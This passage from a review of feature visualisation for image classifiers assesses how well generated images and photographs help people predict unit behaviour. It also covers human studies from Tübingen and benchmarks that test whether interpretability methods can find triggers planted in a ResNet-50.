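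Tagade and Rumbelow provide better evidence by testing a prediction on photographs. Their prototype for "academic gown" contained a prominent face, while the face in their prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, was much weaker. They therefore predicted that a face would lead ResNet-18 to mistake mortarboards for gowns. The network recognised 92.3% of mortarboards photographed without a face and 70.5% of those photographed with one, and its average probability for "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The two sets contained different photographs, so the size of the cap or the visible clothing may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Covering the faces and retesting the same photographs would separate the effect of the face from these other differences.

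In another reply, *Feature Accentuation* reports that its altered photographs of a class produced activations closer to those of natural photographs of the class than the natural photographs were to each other. The method partly guarantees this, since it starts from a photograph and penalises changes to the activations of an early layer. Without the penalty, the activations drifted towards those of ordinary feature visualisations, while a very strong penalty left the picture almost unchanged. Natural activations also would not show that a feature was present in the original photograph, since the method added bus-like features even to a photograph of an iguana.

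### One side of a many-sided unit

An image may activate a unit through the network's normal processing and still show only part of what the unit responds to. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for footballs and 9 for golf balls. A perfect optimiser maximising that activation would always produce a football, and a viewer would not expect the unit to respond strongly to golf balls too.

Unit 143 in module 4a of Inception V1 is a real example. It seemed to detect dogs' heads but responded mainly to fur texture. It also responded to a spoon, which no one would have predicted from its first image.

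The reward for variety that exposed this mistake compares the combinations of channels that different images activate. For each image, *Feature Visualization* calculates a table with the entries

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the activations of two channels at the same position and the sum covers all positions. An entry is large if the two channels tend to be active in the same places. The program then rewards images whose tables point in different directions. Moving a patch of fur to another corner leaves the table unchanged, so the program cannot earn the reward that way. It has to find a different combination of patterns that still activates the unit.

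For unit 9 in module 5a, this produced several types of ball. But the differences can be artificial and may not follow the divisions a person would want, such as footballs in one image and golf balls in another. An alternative is to group a collection of photographs by the activations they produce and make an image for each group. These groups tend to be more natural, but they can include only what the collection contains.

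### Units that respond to unrelated things

Unit 55 in module 4e responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, which have no obvious concept in common. If its feature visualisation showed only a cat, someone investigating why the network had labelled a photograph "sports car" might find the unit active and conclude that the decision relied on something catlike.

Later layers can still distinguish cats from cars when a unit responds to both. Let *u* be that unit's activation, *w* the activation of a wheel detector and *e* that of a detector for pointed ears. If the car logit is *u* + *w* and the cat logit is *u* + *e*, then *u* adds equally to both, and the difference between them depends only on *w* and *e*. Adding a cat's face to a photograph of a car would raise *u* only if the car had not already activated the unit fully, and it would raise the cat logit by at least as much as the car logit.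 The unit's response to both is therefore not evidence that the classifier confuses cats with cars.

Varied images can reveal the mixture, but they don't show which part of it was responsible for a particular decision.

### Bystanders

A *bystander* is something that appears in a unit's images because it often accompanies what the unit responds to. The grass around a cow is a bystander if the unit responds only to the cow.

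Photographs are especially likely to contain things that don't contribute to a high output. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) examined the "Siberian husky" output of ResNet-18 on ImageNet's validation photographs. The output was highest for a photograph of several dogs from the "dogsled" class, and was also high for photographs with snowy backgrounds. They describe the snow as a potential spurious correlation. The snow could raise the husky score by itself, or it could just happen to appear in photographs that score highly because of the dogs. To find out, a researcher would need to test the network on photographs of empty snowfields and of huskies on grass.

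Snow in an image made from noise would be some evidence that snow raises the husky score, though perhaps only slightly. Snow in a generator's image may not be evidence of this, because the generator could have added the snow itself, as it could the arms on its dumbbells.

### Fine patterns that the regulariser removes

A regulariser can also remove something the classifier uses, as the earlier sum with a smooth and a fine pattern showed. For CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output, researchers prefer the images of shiny green skin to the unrecognisable ones from plain ascent, but this preference doesn't show that the network doesn't use the fine patterns when it classifies a photograph.

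According to an essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, researchers adjust their methods, keep the changes that make the images easier to understand, and discard the rest. The essay compares this with a psychologist who alters the rules for excluding participants until a result becomes statistically significant. This is acceptable for exploration, but it cannot test whether networks learn features that people can understand, because the researchers have already selected for images that people can understand.

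The essay adds that fine patterns may be useful in real photographs, citing 2019 work by Ilyas, Santurkar and others. They distinguished *robust features*, which still indicate the right class after a tiny deliberate change to the image, from *non-robust features*, which predict the class in ordinary photographs but which a tiny change can reverse. In one experiment, they altered photographs almost invisibly until a standard network assigned them to another class, then relabelled them with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these pictures classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations therefore contained information useful for classifying real photographs, and a penalty on fine detail could hide that information.

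Not all the speckle from plain ascent shows useful features. Some of it comes from the checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and an optimiser can also combine real features in ways that never occur in photographs. Researchers therefore need to test whether the network relies on the speckle, just as they do with a recognisable arm.

Adversarial training partly addresses this problem. It trains a network on images altered to cause mistakes, which discourages the network from using non-robust features. Geirhos and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained this way. Its activations for visualisations and photographs were closer together than those in an ordinary ResNet-50, and for some units a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the visualisation did. But a small detector trained on images from Inception V1 could still distinguish the visualisations from photographs with 99.19%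 accuracy. The researchers ran the layer-by-layer check only on Inception V1, so these results don't show whether adversarial training also makes the activations natural.

Images from a robust network also cannot replace images from an ordinary one, because the robust network may have stopped using the patterns that an auditor of the ordinary network needs to know about.

### Choosing examples by relevance

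All these failures come from choosing images by how strongly they activate a unit. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) instead selects photographs by how much the unit contributed to the output.

Their method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, the attribution method that Görgün and colleagues used, which here runs from a class score back to the pixels. If unit *i* contributes *z*ᵢⱼ (its activation times a weight) to the total *z*ⱼ of unit *j*, it receives the share

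*R*(*i* from *j*) = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

of that unit's relevance *R*ⱼ. Suppose a unit's total of 8 consists of 6 from a fur channel and 2 from an eye channel, and its relevance to "dog" is 4. Fur then receives 3 and eyes receive 1.

Concept Relevance Propagation adds a filter to the backward pass. At a chosen layer, the program sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, then continues propagating relevance down to the pixels. This produces a heat map of the pixels that contributed to the class through that channel. An ordinary attribution map adds all the channels together, so it cannot show whether a bird's red stripe mattered for its colour or its shape.

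The program describes the channel by displaying the photographs in which the channel's relevance, summed over all positions, is highest. Achtibat and colleagues call this Relevance Maximization. The selected photographs depend on the class, so one channel can have several sets of examples. For a mixed unit like the one for cats, foxes and cars, examples selected for a car class should show what the unit contributes to decisions about cars.

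Four channels in a late layer of VGG-16, a network from 2014, were all active on the buttons in photographs of remote controls, but they affected the classification differently. Two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did the opposite. The fourth received no relevance for "remote control" and mattered mainly for "typewriter keyboard". Photographs chosen by activation would show buttons for all four, making the channels appear to do the same job.

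Achtibat and colleagues also examined a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. For the channels that responded to the watermark, examples chosen by activation seemed to show white strokes, but examples chosen by relevance showed written characters. The researchers then switched off the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark region, one after another. The network could still recognise the safe without them, although the watermark had helped. One of these channels was also relevant to classes such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photographs contained similar watermarks, and it had legitimate uses in detecting a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

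They also asked people to judge from explanations whether a black border around a picture had influenced a network, with 25 participants for each method. Those who saw relevance-based examples and maps were right 89.1% of the time when the border mattered. When it did not, they were right 72.6% of the time, so they wrongly said the border had mattered in more than a quarter of those cases. With the next best method, an ordinary attribution map, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%.

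Relevance is an estimate, and the basic rule for computing it can produce large scores that nearly cancel. If two units' contributions of 10 and −9 add up to 1, the rule splits an output relevance of 1 into 10 for one unit and −9 for the other. Practical versions modify the rule, and the scores depend on which version is used. Photographs selected by relevance also still contain irrelevant objects, although the heat map can mask some of them out. Switching off channels gives stronger evidence than relevance scores alone, and editing the watermark out of the photograph would test whether the network relies on the watermark.

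### Realism and faithfulness

*Feature Visualization* arranges methods by how strongly they constrain the image, with photographs at the strong end. Stronger constraints make the image more realistic and more like the images people use the network on, but also more likely to contain misleading details that only tend to appear alongside what the network responds to.

Zhou and colleagues formalise this trade-off. They call a set of images faithful if it activates the unit strongly enough on average, and interpretable if its distribution stays close to that of natural images. They prove that, for the same average activation, their reweighting stays at least as close to the natural distribution as a hard activation threshold does. In a test that used points on a plane instead of images, the distance from the original distribution was 0.51 with reweighting and 0.62 with the threshold, where 0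 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

This definition of faithfulness is narrower than the everyday meaning. Dumbbell pictures whose arms come from the prior could satisfy both of its conditions and still provide little evidence of whether the dumbbell score depends on arms.

An accurate visualisation can also look wrong. If a classifier recognises cows only by the grass, the most informative image for its cow output would be an empty lawn. A viewer might dismiss that image as a failed visualisation. It could also fail the check by Geirhos and colleagues, because a lawn would not activate the units for hides and legs that photographs of cows activate. A realistic cow on grass would pass. An image therefore needs to pass the check only if it is meant to represent a whole photograph. For an image that isolates one cue, failing may be the correct result. Methods that copy the activations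 of photographs, like that of Görgün and colleagues, also favour the realistic cow, because those activations include the units for hides and legs.

A broader argument concerns *perceptual bias*, the difference between how people expect a vision system to represent the world and how it actually does. More varied training photographs would not remove this bias, because it comes partly from the network's design. A network may respond to fine texture where people look for shapes, and it may spread one object over many units that also help represent other objects. Regularisers hide the texture, and learned priors reassemble the scattered parts into whole objects. On this view, each step that makes an image easier to read also makes it a less accurate record of the network, so people should treat feature visualisations as illustrations rather than exact records.

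A legible image can still be misleading, but making an image more legible does not always make it less accurate, at least if accuracy includes how the network processes photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow's constraints made their images both easier to recognise and closer to photographs in the activations they produced. Adversarial training can also reduce the conflict between legibility and accuracy, by changing the network instead of the image. Unconstrained images avoid the biases of a prior, but they may combine patterns that the network never encounters together in use.

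## Whether the images help people predict a network

An image that is easy to read helps an auditor only if it leads to correct expectations about the network. Geirhos and colleagues defined understanding a unit as being able to predict its response to a new image, and experiments can measure how well people do this. Most of the experiments so far come from one research group in Tübingen, Germany.

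### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on units inside a network. Each participant saw two photographs and had to pick the one that activated a channel of Inception V1 very strongly; the other activated it very weakly. Participants also saw nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. The references were either images generated by the method of *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet.

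Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82 ± 4% of the time with generated images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without any references, they were right close to 50% of the time, about what guessing would give. They were also more confident with photographs than with generated images, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

These percentages look higher than they are, because half of all guesses are correct. Suppose that a participant knows the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guesses in the rest. The share of correct answers is then

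*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*p* − 1

On this simple model, participants knew the answer 64% of the time with generated images and 84% of the time with photographs.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, participants scored 65 ± 5% if it was generated and 73 ± 4% if it was a photograph. With the full set of 18, they scored 72 ± 4% and 91 ± 3%, so 18 generated images helped about as much as one photograph. The score for the full set of generated images was ten points lower than the 82% in the first experiment, while the score for photographs hardly changed, so the 82% may be too high.

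People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who did not. Borowski and colleagues also checked whether researchers publish only their clearest images. Participants did slightly better on channels chosen for being easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Photographs helped more than generated images in most layers.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references, because the two images participants choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer for an auditor whose classifier will only receive photographs. But participants can also match pictures by their general appearance without working out what the channel responds to.

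A participant can choose correctly in this test without learning which concept a classifier mainly relies on. Of the two dumbbell classifiers, *F* relies mainly on the dumbbell and *G* mainly on the arm, but both have the same ideal image, a dumbbell with an arm. The strong photograph would show both objects and the weak one neither, so a participant who had seen the ideal image would choose correctly every time for both classifiers.

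Participants can also succeed by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating references make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. A participant can then reject a photograph of corn without knowing what the unit does detect. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating references with images that contain almost no information about the unit. Anyone who still scores above 50% must be using other information, such as the weak references. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the weak references were important to their choices, and scores tended to be higher when the screen included them.

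### Whether the images isolate causes

*Feature Visualization* gives a reason to expect generated images to be more useful than photographs: optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the face, so the photographs that activate an eye detector look much like those that activate a face detector. Optimisation that starts from noise is unlikely to add a face unless the face raises the activation. If this is right and people can interpret the images, generated images should be especially good at showing how a detector's activation changes when part of a picture is removed.

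Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel of Inception V1 and covered a 90-pixel-wide square in each. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

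The experiment involved 323 crowd workers, and the analysis used 50 in each of five groups. Each group saw different references. One saw a mixture of five photographs and four generated images, and another saw photographs blurred except for the patch that mattered most to the channel. Two of the researchers also took the test to estimate the best that people could do.

| References | Crowd workers correct | Two researchers correct |
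|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred outside one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of reference helped a little, and the crowd workers did equally well with each. Some rules that use no references came close. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer part of the picture. Participants who saw generated images agreed with one another less than those who saw photographs (0.14 compared with 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so generated images seem easier to interpret in different ways.

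The result is good evidence that people do not learn more about causes from these images than from photographs. It is weaker evidence about whether the images isolate causes, because of where the squares were. For the dumbbell classifier *F*, the most damaging square would cover the dumbbell and the least damaging one might cover bare floor. For *G*, the most damaging square would cover the arm and the least damaging one might again cover the floor. A participant who thought both objects mattered would choose correctly for both classifiers. A stricter test would cover the arm in one copy and the dumbbell in the other, so that the correct choice would be different for *F* and *G*.

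Zimmermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a fixed-size square cannot precisely cover whatever the unit responds to. Even so, their participants often chose wrongly in a task that should have been easier than telling the arm from the dumbbell.

Fel and colleagues ran into the problem with the squares when they adapted the test to class outputs. In a pilot with 42 people, participants who saw no references were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main experiment, they moved that square to another object in the photograph or to a different part of the same object.

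The main experiment covered 19 classes and three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer), and the analysis included 174 people. Images made by the method of *Feature Visualization* gave no significant advantage over seeing no images. MACO's images helped, and the plain version multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right about 79% with them. Participants found the transformer the hardest of the three networks to predict.

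This is the best evidence so far that generated images can help people predict the effect of a change to a photograph. But the experiment had no group that saw photographs as references, so it does not show whether MACO's images are better than photographs. The images may also have helped simply by revealing the class. Someone who recognises a hot dog in them knows not to choose the copy with the hot dog covered, and the words "hot dog" might have worked just as well.

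### Larger and newer networks

Most of these results come from Inception V1. Researchers had reasons to hope that later networks would be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so each unit may be less likely to combine several concepts, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks. The smallest was Inception V1, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

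More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, but people did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on Inception V1.

Photographs helped people more than generated images did in every network where the researchers compared the two. They generated no images for the transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so. Adversarial training improved people's scores with generated images, but photographs still helped far more. Scores with generated images also tended to be lower for networks that classified more accurately.

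The researchers then made the choice harder for two of the networks. They kept the same references but replaced the most extreme photographs in each pair with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. That is still a very strong response, since only about 12,000 photographs in a collection of 1.2 million would activate the unit more. People's scores fell almost to 50% with generated images and also fell sharply with photographs. Units that people had predicted well in the easy version were not reliably easy to predict in the harder one.

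Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder version was unfair. If a unit's strong and moderate activations formed separate groups, the reference images might illustrate a different behaviour from the one being tested. They found no such groups, because the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. But different content could still produce strong and moderate activations within a smooth distribution. The ResNet-50 channel that Oikarinen and Weng examined responded to snow at the top of its range and to dog-like animals lower down. Some of the failures may therefore come from units that behave differently at different activation levels, in which case their strongest responses would still be a poor guide to their overall behaviour.

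### Measuring interpretability without people

Human tests are expensive. Testing all the units of Inception V1, roughly seven thousand, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to judge how similar two pictures look to people. For each of the two photographs, the program computes the average similarity *s* to the strong references and to the weak ones. It combines them as

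*d* = [*s*(strong photograph, strong references) − *s*(strong photograph, weak references)] − [*s*(weak photograph, strong references) − *s*(weak photograph, weak references)]

If the strong photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the weak photograph has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5, then *d* = 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. A positive *d* makes the correct choice more likely than the wrong one. The estimated probability of a correct choice is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*αd*)), where the constant *α* sets how strongly *d* affects the probability. The unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of photographs.

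The scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores for the same units. Because the human scores are noisy, the researchers estimated that no measure could do much better than 0.82. They also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, then recruited 236 new participants. The participants did best on the units rated easiest, worst on those rated hardest, and in between on randomly chosen units.

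The researchers used this tool to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, with photographs as references. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate networks tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). Inception V1 had the highest average. Much of the early research on feature visualisation studied this network, so the results may be too optimistic for others.

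The same pattern appeared while a ResNet-50 was training. Its average score peaked after the first of 100 passes through the training photographs, then fell as its accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. In an exploratory test, features from sparse autoencoders scored no better overall than the original units. By contrast, people in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* rated such features clearer than single neurons, but that study used different networks and a different measure.

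DreamSim only compares how the pictures on the screen look, yet it reproduces people's scores almost as closely as the noise allows. A high score on the human test therefore doesn't prove that people have identified what the unit responds to.

### Asking people whether the images are clear

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, their method of matching the activations of real photographs, with several automatic measures. They also asked 58 volunteers to rate or describe its images in a three-part study.

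- **Rating against a word.** Participants saw the name of a class and images from different methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each image reflected the word. There were ten classes.
- **Rating against photographs.** Participants saw pieces of photographs that strongly activated a neuron inside the network, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the generated images reflected them. There were ten sets.
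- **Describing an image.** Participants saw nine images without labels and described each in a word or a short phrase. A language program then measured how close each description was in meaning to the name of the class.

VITAL did best in all three parts. For the unlabelled images, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. At the 5th percentile, its similarity was nearly 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

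Participants in this study did not have to predict anything about the network. Görgün and colleagues note that the word in the first part gives away what the image is meant to show. The second part also favours VITAL, because its program starts from strongly activating pieces of photographs and is designed to match the activations they produce.

The third part avoids both problems, but it measures whether people can recognise the class. An ordinary photograph of an espresso would score very well despite containing no information about the classifier. An image of a dumbbell with an arm copied from the reference photographs would also be easy to name, whether or not the classifier relied on arms. Zhou and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Their six raters described each set of images and scored its clarity. Zhou and colleagues then measured how closely the descriptions agreed, but people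 can agree on a wrong description.

Görgün and colleagues also ran a smaller study with covered photographs that is more relevant to prediction. It had 42 participants and used four class outputs and nine inner neurons of ResNet50.

| Images | Correct for class outputs | Correct for inner neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| *Feature Visualization* method | 90.5% | 87.3% |
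| DeepInversion, an earlier method for classes only | 100% | – |

If each participant answered one question per method about the class outputs, VITAL's lead over MACO on those outputs is three answers out of 42. The comparison also lacks scores for people who saw photographs or no references. These baselines matter because participants in Fel and colleagues' pilot were right 83% of the time without references. The study therefore supports only the claim that VITAL's images are at least as helpful as the other generated images on a small set of units.

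### From a unit's activation to the classifier's decision

Most of these experiments tested whether people could predict the responses of units inside a network, and someone who can do that may still be unable to predict the classifier's decision. In the earlier example of a portrait classifier, a participant could correctly predict the hair unit's response to every photograph and still not know how much that unit affects the decision.

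The experiments on class outputs come closer to testing what a classifier relies on, because covering part of a photograph and checking a class score is a rough intervention test. But a class score can change without changing the label. If covering an arm lowers the "dumbbell" logit from 5 to 4 while the next highest logit stays at 2, someone who predicted the drop would be right, but the label would still be "dumbbell".

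Participants in these tests also compared only two options, both chosen by the researchers. An auditor usually starts without any options and has to think of the arm, the watermark or the hairstyle before testing it. Experiments in which people search for a dependency that researchers planted in a classifier are closer to an auditor's work.

Averages also hide large differences between units. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test with covered photographs, people did well on a channel that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but on most channels they were close to chance or only a little above it. DreamSim scores could help an auditor find the units that people are likely to predict well, but the auditor would still have to measure how much each of those units contributes to the decision.

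## Tests on classifiers with planted dependencies

Researchers have no list of the cues that an ordinary classifier depends on, so they can't check whether an explanation is right. They can instead build a dependency into a classifier, make images for the affected class, and ask people who haven't been told the cue to identify it. If the classifier labels photographs containing a fork as "cicada", the images made for "cicada" should lead people to name the fork.

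A planted cue may also be absent from every existing collection of photographs. In that case, nobody can find it by looking through the classifier's mistakes on a test set, which is often the easiest way to find an ordinary fault.

### Twelve triggers in one network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested nine ways of making images on a ResNet-50 with 12 planted triggers, each of which makes the network predict an unrelated class. Their paper, *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, was later retitled *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*.

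- **Patches** are small pictures pasted onto a photograph. A smiley face leads to "bullfrog" and a clownfish to "albatross".
- **Styles** change the texture of the whole photograph. A photograph redrawn in the style of elephant skin becomes "ice cream".
- **Natural objects** appear in unaltered photographs. A fork leads to "cicada", an apple to "bucket", a sandwich to "cellphone" and a donut to "spoonbill".

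Half of the patches and styles work only on photographs of one class. A green star, for example, turns a wallet into an "orangutan".

Four of the nine methods were forms of feature visualisation, which differed in what the program maximised and how it represented the image. The program maximised either the target class's logit or one of ten hidden units in the layer just before the output. To choose the hidden units, Casper and colleagues ran ordinary photographs through the network, doubled the activation of one unit at a time, and kept the ten that raised the target logit most on average. The program represented the image either as a sum of waves, as in *Feature Visualization*, or through a small "pattern network" that calculated each pixel's colour from its position. In the second case, the program adjusted the pattern network's weights instead of the pixels.

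The other five methods try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a pattern that changes how the network classifies other photographs. TABOR optimises a trigger with penalties on its size, and the adversarial patch method adjusts the pixels of a patch. A third existing method adjusts the internal activations of an image generator, so that the patch looks more like a real object. Casper and colleagues added two variants of this third method. One retrains the generator to produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches about 265,000 pieces of real photographs for those that produce activations similar to those of the generated patches, then keeps the ten that work best when pasted into other photographs.

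For each trigger, 100 people saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, adjusted activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 | 1 |
| Generator, retrained (new) | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 | 2 |
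| SNAFUE (new) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 | 3 |
| Feature visualisation: output, pattern network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 | 4 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Feature visualisation: hidden units, pattern network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 | 6 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 | 7 |
| Feature visualisation: output, waves | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 8= |
| Feature visualisation: hidden units, waves | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 | 8= |
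| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 | – |

### What people could and could not find

People scored 12% with images made with waves, which was no better than guessing, and 37% with images made with a pattern network for the same outputs of the same classifier. Whether they found the trigger therefore depended heavily on how the images were made, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

Most of the earlier experiments on Inception V1 used the wave method, which did help people choose between two photographs there. Its failure here may be partly due to the settings. Casper and colleagues used a standard software library, and some runs for hidden units failed and produced plain grey pictures. Fel and colleagues had also found that this method works poorly on newer designs.

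Feature visualisation of the output with a pattern network was the best single method for patches, and 97% of people recognised the smiley face. This method did much worse on natural objects, where the three methods based on a generator or on real photographs scored between 71% and 80%. Presumably, people recognise an object such as a sandwich more easily when the image comes from a method that has learned from photographs.

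Planted triggers of this kind don't test whether a method can distinguish a cue the classifier relies on from one that merely tends to appear with the object. A generator may add companion objects by itself, like the arm on a dumbbell, but sandwiches don't usually accompany cellphones, so a sandwich in an image made for "cellphone" almost certainly reflects the classifier.

Some images led people to do much worse than guessing. Guessing would be right about 12% of the time, but only 1% of people chose the strawberry patch from the pattern-network images of the output. With the retrained generator's images, everyone identified the sandwich, but only 1% identified the fork. Scores this far below chance mean that the images resembled one of the wrong options. Averages over 12 triggers hide these failures, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell by looking at an image whether it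 is accurate or misleading.

When the images were legible at all, hidden units were less useful than outputs (24% compared with 37%). Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many units, and that single units also respond to many things unrelated to it. The way they chose the units may have contributed, because it could have missed the ones that mattered. If a unit responds only to the trigger, its activation is zero on most ordinary photographs, so doubling it changes nothing.

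No method revealed the styles. TABOR scored 27%, but its images were close to random noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones. This is a general weakness of multiple-choice tests, because an image can lead people to the right answer by resembling it slightly more than the seven alternatives, even if nobody would have named the trigger unprompted.

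The researchers also tested CLIP on the same questions. Its average confidence in the right answer did not exceed 21% for any method, so people still judge such images better than CLIP does.

Attribution maps did poorly on a simpler task, locating the trigger in pictures that already contained it. Casper and colleagues compared 16 kinds of map with the true position of each patch. Only occlusion consistently did better than a program that marks edges. Occlusion covers one part of the picture after another and measures how the classifier's output changes, so it is a crude intervention test.

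### Whether planted triggers resemble ordinary cues

Most of the planted triggers override everything else in the picture, whereas an ordinary cue usually adds to the evidence for a class, as the presence of a person does for "tennis racket". The four patches changed the classifier's answer to the target class in 92% to 98% of photographs, and the four styles did so in 82% to 100%. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such strong links may make planted triggers much easier to find than real faults.

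The natural objects are closer to ordinary cues, because they worked only 31% to 43% of the time. A fork, for example, made the classifier output "cicada" in 31% of cases. Yet with most of the better methods, people identified natural objects more often than the other triggers. Styles were among the strongest triggers, but nobody could identify them reliably, so strength alone doesn't explain which triggers people find. The comparison between types is rough, because people chose from words for natural objects and from pictures for patches and styles.

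Whether viewers notice a cue may depend more on how out of place it looks than on how strongly the classifier relies on it. A viewer will notice a fork in an image made for "cicada" because it obviously doesn't belong there, but may think nothing of an arm holding a dumbbell. Ordinary spurious cues usually belong in the scene, which is how the classifier learned them, so a test with a planted fork is weak evidence of how well people would notice them.

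Survey participants were also told that there was something to find. Every question about a trigger concerned a class that had one, so the results measure how often a method misses a dependency but not how often it suggests one that doesn't exist. An auditor needs both figures, because a fork in an image is much weaker evidence of a dependency if images of ordinary classes also regularly seem to show suspicious objects.

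### Secret triggers and a contest

The same network contained four more natural-object triggers that the researchers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that included identifying them. Entrants could use any method and had no list of options, so the contest was closer to an audit than the survey was. The secret triggers were also weaker, changing the network's answer in only 18% to 40% of cases.

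| Entry | Spoon → "lawn mower" | Carrot → "drum" | Chair → "coho salmon" | Potted plant → "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

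Tagade and Rumbelow's three correct guesses using Prototype Generation, their form of feature visualisation, are the best evidence so far that such images can lead an expert to an unknown dependency. But three is a small sample, and the rules also allowed other evidence. In a separate part of the contest, new groups of 100 people took the multiple-choice test on the original 12 triggers, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page ranks Prototype Generation last of the four featured entries on that test.

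Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the class logit tended to hide planted triggers behind the stronger features that the network had learned for the class. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that an image has limited room, that *c* is the share filled with cicada parts and *f* the share filled with forks, and that the logit is

*z* = 10*c* + 6*f*, with *c* + *f* = 1

The logit is highest, at 10, when *c* = 1 and *f* = 0, so the ideal image contains no fork, although forks have a large effect on the logit. Tagade and Rumbelow changed their objective and rewarded variety among the images, but the natural features of the class still tended to dominate.

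FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 address this by penalising images that resemble the target class. In the example, subtracting 5*c* leaves 5*c* + 6*f*, so the best image now shows only the fork. FEUD then describes the result in words with CLIP and redraws it with a diffusion model. RFLA-Gen2 improves on the retrained generator, and its images scored above the previous best of 49% in the multiple-choice test.

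On an ordinary classifier, the same penalty could remove the cue that an auditor is looking for. Photographs of dumbbells usually activate any units that respond to arms, so a method that steers away from typical dumbbell activations might also steer away from arms.

*TextCAVs* (2024) adapts the concept directions of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues so that they need no example pictures. A trained linear map converts CLIP's representation of a word into a direction in the classifier's activations, so a user can test "carrot" by typing it. The method generates no images, and the user still has to think of each concept or have it on a list.

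The two entries that identified all four triggers both compared the altered network with an unaltered one. *TextCAVs*, for instance, ranks concepts by how much more they matter to the altered network. This filters out nearly everything that an ordinary ImageNet classifier relies on. An auditor who wants to know whether a commercial classifier depends on arms normally can't make this comparison, because they have no copy of it that is known to ignore arms.

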